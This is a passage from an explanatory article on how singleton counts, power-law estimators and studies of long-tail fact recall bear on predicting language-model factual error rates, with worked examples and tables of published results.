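The power-law method also did better on words from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, on email senders and on Twitter hashtags. But Favaro and Naulet drew their samples at random from each complete dataset. Random sampling breaks up bursts and mixes old text with new, so these tests support the assumption about the tail but don't show that the method can predict next year's hashtags from this year's.

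The assumption can also fail beyond the range of the data. Favaro and Naulet simulated populations in which α is 0.5 for the more common kinds and 0.4 for the rest. When the change comes at a rank that a sample of 1,000 barely reaches, the method estimates α at about 0.5 and predicts far too many new kinds. With t = 50, the total list becomes about seven times as long if α is 0.5, but only about five times as long if α is 0.4. They point out that data can never confirm a power law, only refute it, so predictions far beyond the sample need outside evidence about how the data arise.

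### A test on web text

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, tested Good-Turing on text of the kind used to train language models. They were mainly studying a sudden form of overfitting. When they gave a small model a lookup table for short token sequences and trained it repeatedly on the same text, its predictions on new text got sharply worse at the start of each new pass. They suspected that the model was learning to rule out continuations it had not seen, so they measured how common unseen continuations are.

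They counted every sequence of two or three tokens in about 50 million tokens of training text, along with the token that followed it. They then checked 49 million positions in a separate part of the collection. They called a continuation *novel* if the sequence had occurred in the training text but that token had never followed it there.

Good-Turing can predict the novel share from the training text alone. The estimate for sequences seen once comes from setting aside one occurrence of each sequence seen twice and checking whether its continuation matches that of the other occurrence. For sequences seen n times, the same method uses those seen n + 1 times.

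| Sequence length | Novel after one appearance, measured | Novel after one appearance, estimated | Estimate as a share of measurement, all frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 79.0% | 69.9% | 87–89% |
| Three tokens | 78.0% | 66.9% | 86–94% |

The estimate followed the trend closely for sequences seen between 1 and 1,000 times, but it was always too low. The measured share also fell slowly, as a heavy tail would imply. For two-token sequences, it fell by only about 40% when the number of appearances increased tenfold.

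Yu and colleagues conclude that a difference between the two parts of the collection can't be the only cause of the shortfall, because they found a similar shortfall when they split the training text itself in two. They note that natural text is not made of independent draws. Bursts and copies would push the estimate in this direction, although the test doesn't separate their effects.

Church and Gale's much smaller error on news text is a poor guide to the error on web text, because their odd-even split divided each burst between the two halves, so repetition within a story affected both equally. A shortfall of around a tenth is more realistic for short token sequences on the web. Nobody has made the same measurement for facts, where matching errors could outweigh the effect of bursts and reverse the direction of the overall error.

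### Counting facts in trillions of tokens

Computers can count exact strings even in very large corpora. The windowed estimator needs only the first and last position of each kind, so its running time grows in proportion to the text's length. Facts are harder to count because a program must first recognize them in ordinary sentences. Extracting and matching every fact in trillions of tokens would take a lot of computation, and errors would create false singletons.

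A researcher can, however, estimate the singleton rate for one type of fact from a sample. The rate is a share of statements, so the researcher can pick 1,000 birthday statements at random and search the whole corpus for other statements of the same birthdays. If 200 have no match, the singleton rate is about 20%, with a sampling margin of about 2.5 percentage points. People or a language model can check every possible match for a sample this size, but couldn't do so for every fact in the corpus.

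The method works only for someone who can search the complete training text. Counting singletons in a small extract gives the missing mass of the extract, which is much larger than that of the full text. Under a power law with α = 1/2, a 1% extract has ten times the singleton rate of the whole. Even a search of the full text will make the rate too high if it misses unusual wordings.

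## Does the theory hold for rarely mentioned people and things?

Even in a text without bursts, copies or matching errors, f1/n describes the facts people write about, and users may ask about others. Suppose a training text contains one million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 90% concern 1,000 famous people. The rest concern a million obscure people, all equally likely to come up, so each of them gets a tenth of a mention on average. The expected counts are:

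| Times mentioned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of obscure people | 904,837 | 90,484 | 4,524 | 155 |

Each famous person has about 900 mentions, so all the singletons are obscure people and f1/n is about 9%. This estimate is correct. Obscure people account for 10% of mentions and the text lacks 90% of these people, so 9% of further mentions will concern someone new. But the text also lacks the birthdays of about 90% of all the people, counted equally, so a user who picked names at random would nearly always pick someone the model had never read about. The 9% is much lower because it weights people by how often others write about them.

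Real lists can be even more lopsided. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) ranked IMDb titles by number of votes. The top 767 had a third of all votes, and the 7.5 million least popular, 99.94% of all titles, shared the last third. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places and other subjects in OLMo 3's training text and also found a long tail.

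Sun and colleagues point out that the query logs of the major language models and search engines are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many of users' questions are about the famous and how many are about the obscure. Famous people might even make up a larger share of users' questions than of mentions in the training text, in which case 9% would be too high.

### What one mention is worth

Kalai and colleagues' singleton-rate theorem uses singletons, facts that appear exactly once in the training data, only to estimate how much is absent from that data. It doesn't imply that models fail on singletons and get everything else right. Real models recall some facts after one mention and miss others after hundreds.

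In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate how often the text gives the answer, since only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

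To test whether rare questions are simply harder, the researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the model had already got most of those wrong. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on rare questions.

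Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They ranked the 14,000 questions in their PopQA dataset by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least viewed subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%.

Sun and colleagues told models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident, and recorded wrong answers separately from missing ones. They divided subjects into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity:

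| Model and result | Most popular | Middle | Least popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, right | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, right | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |

Both models gave fewer correct answers about obscure subjects. Llama 2 also gave more wrong answers about them, but GPT-4 gave fewer because it abstained more often. How often texts mention something is therefore a better guide to whether a model will answer correctly than to whether it will give a false answer.

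### Recall in newer models

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested singletons directly. They searched the whole training text of OLMo 2 for subjects whose names appear exactly once, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. A random guess would be right 25% of the time. They also tested questions about events after the model's release, which it can't have read about:

| Model size, in parameters | Subjects named once | Frequent subjects | Later events |
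|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 54% | 87% | 33–34% |
| 13 billion | 61% | 88% | 36–38% |
| 32 billion | 68% | 92% | 44% |

If the largest model knew some of the answers about singletons and guessed the rest at random, its score of 68% would mean it knew 58% of the answers. But it also scored 44% on questions about later events, which suggests it can often rule out wrong options. If it could guess that well about singletons, it would know only about 43% of the answers. Both figures are rough, because the questions about later events are of a different type and a subject may also appear in the text under another name. Even so, a single mention often seems to be enough for a model to recognize an answer.

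Producing an answer is harder than recognizing it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and had it supply the missing name or date, or answer a question about it. They then asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and two directions, and counted the model as knowing it only if it usually answered all four questions correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced the failures to 11% to 12%.

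The difference between rare and common facts was mostly one of recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results for the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages were:

| Result | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation therefore looks too pessimistic, although the questions are different. However, a fact on a little-read Wikipedia page may not be rare in training text, because developers probably give Wikipedia priority.

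In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on rarer facts. Many questions name a little-known computer scientist and ask for their field and one piece of their work. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by which of six reference models could answer them. On the sixth tier, GPT-5 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 67%. On the seventh, which none of the reference models could answer, the typical model scored about 8% and the best scored 22% to 28%, partly through lucky guesses. These tiers don't correspond to fixed numbers of mentions, so the scores show that a tail of unknown facts remains but not at how many mentions it begins.

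Larger models knew more about rarely mentioned people and things. Overall accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Among open models of the same size, newer ones were not measurably more accurate than older ones, although newer models usually reason much better for their size. Li's explanation is that a model has to store arbitrary facts, however well it reasons.

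A test of supposedly rare facts can be easy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,094 questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove, choosing facts on which sources disagree. The three strongest models missed every documented answer only 2% to 3% of the time, while a model with 2 billion parameters did so 81% of the time. But facts from obscure pages are not necessarily rare. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, and every answer needed support from an authoritative public source.

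### How many exposures a fact needs

Researchers can control how often a model sees a fact by inventing the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of imaginary people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work, and the other five take about 47 bits to specify.

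The earlier capacity figures for facts, 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100, come from these experiments. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the facts about roughly four million people after 1,000 exposures, or two million after 100. These are maximums, so a model that is below its capacity may need fewer exposures to learn a particular fact.

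Other text in the training set can make rare facts much harder to store. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the models' capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, the models stored somewhat less than they did after 100 exposures to the biographies alone. Putting a marker before each biography, as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. Two training sets can therefore have the same table of counts for facts but produce models with very different error rates.

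*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) extends these experiments to natural text by inserting invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at about 1,000. Learning was faster than in studies that count mentions of a subject, perhaps because many of those mentions don't state the fact being tested.

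OLMo 2's success with singletons shows that these thresholds don't apply to every model. Ye and colleagues' models are about 20 to 90 times larger than the 360-million-parameter models, and their questions may have been easier to guess. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore proposes comparing models by the whole curve of recall against the number of times a fact has appeared, instead of looking for the moment a model learns it.

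Developers can also increase the number of exposures without finding new sources. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, another language model wrote 40 versions of each biography, so 25 passes through the text gave 1,000 exposures. Rewording a real obituary this way can help a model learn a birthday that appears only once on the web, but, as with repeated examples, it doesn't change the missing mass.

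### Clues, names and directions

Models can sometimes guess a fact correctly even if their training text never states it. In PopQA, accuracy on questions about countries was high and did not depend on the subject's popularity, which Mallen and colleagues attribute to clues such as those in names. Clues can also help a model guess dates. Li notes that an institution's founding year probably falls between 1500 and 2025, so a blind guess is right about once in 500 times. If the institution's name reveals the decade, the chance rises to one in ten. The singleton-rate theorem excludes such clues by assuming that every possible answer is equally likely.

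A model can also infer an answer from related facts. For example, if it has read about someone's school and first job, it can estimate their age. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning let models answer questions about 5% to 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. Some of these answers may be inferences, but in other cases the storage test may have missed a fact the model had stored.

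Models can also fail on facts that their training text does contain, for example because of the name used in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts using different names for the same person or thing. Pythia 12B gave the right occupation for the DJ David Guetta but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of that model, changing the name turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right in 24% of pairs. The models handled small spelling differences better than aliases or abbreviations.

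Nishida and colleagues found that the total number of mentions of a subject, under all its names, often helped to predict accuracy even after they controlled for how common the name in the question was. A model can therefore partly recall under one name what it learned under another. But counting all the names together would hide real differences in recall between them.

A fact can also be easier to recall in one direction than the other. A model may recall that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first show there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when asked in the direction of the original text and 74% when asked in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, the reverse questions were no harder, so the models had stored the connection but could not always recall it. Reasoning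 reduced GPT-5's gap from nine points to two.

A model that can search for documents doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters, given one retrieved passage per question, outperformed GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. For popular subjects, misleading passages sometimes made large models less accurate, so the researchers used retrieval only for subjects below a popularity threshold. This improved accuracy and halved the cost of running GPT-3.

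Kandpal and colleagues found that a standard search method was somewhat less likely to find the answer when the training text contained few relevant documents. When they gave the model the right paragraph, questions about rare subjects were no longer harder than questions about common ones. So when a model can search, its gaps depend mainly on what is missing from the documents it can find.

### An error curve in place of the singleton rate

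To predict how often users will get wrong answers, we need to know what they ask and how well the model does at each frequency. Let qr be the share of users' questions whose answers appear r times in the training text, and let er be the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly. Then

error rate = q0e0 + q1e1 + q2e2 + … = Σ qr er.

The usual floor is a special case of this sum. If users ask about facts as often as the text mentions them, q0 is the missing mass. If the model also gets every absent fact wrong and every other fact right, the sum reduces to q0, which f1/n estimates.

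In the example with a million obscure people, suppose the model always gives a date and has these invented error rates: 100% for people the text never mentions, 60% for those mentioned once, 50% for obscure people mentioned twice or more, and 5% for the famous people with about 900 mentions. The last column of the table below assumes the model can also search, which lowers its error rate to 20% for all the obscure people and leaves it at 5% for the famous ones.

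| Questions about obscure people | Questions about absent people | Error rate | Error rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| 10%, as in the training text | 9.0% | 14.1% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 50.6% | 12.5% |
| 99.9%, everyone equally often | 90.4% | 96.1% | 20.0% |

The singleton rate is 9% in every row. When questions match the training text, absent people account for 9.0 points of the 14.1% error rate, famous people for 4.5 and rarely mentioned people for 0.6. Famous people contribute so much because 90% of the questions are about them. If only 1% of questions are about obscure people, the error rate is below the singleton rate, so the singleton rate is not even a minimum for the error rate these users would see.

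The curve has to come from tests of the model, because the training text alone doesn't determine it. A developer could take a sample of users' questions, search the training text for each answer, and measure the error rate for each number of mentions. But anyone who has real questions with known answers can calculate the overall error rate without counting mentions.

The counts help predict the error rate when the questions change. Suppose the developer has measured the curve for birthdays and then offers the same model to genealogists, who ask mostly about obscure people. The developer can combine the old curve with the new mix of questions to predict the new error rate before checking any of the genealogists' answers. This works only for the same type of fact. A model can often guess nationalities from names, so a curve for nationalities would predict far too few errors for birthdays.
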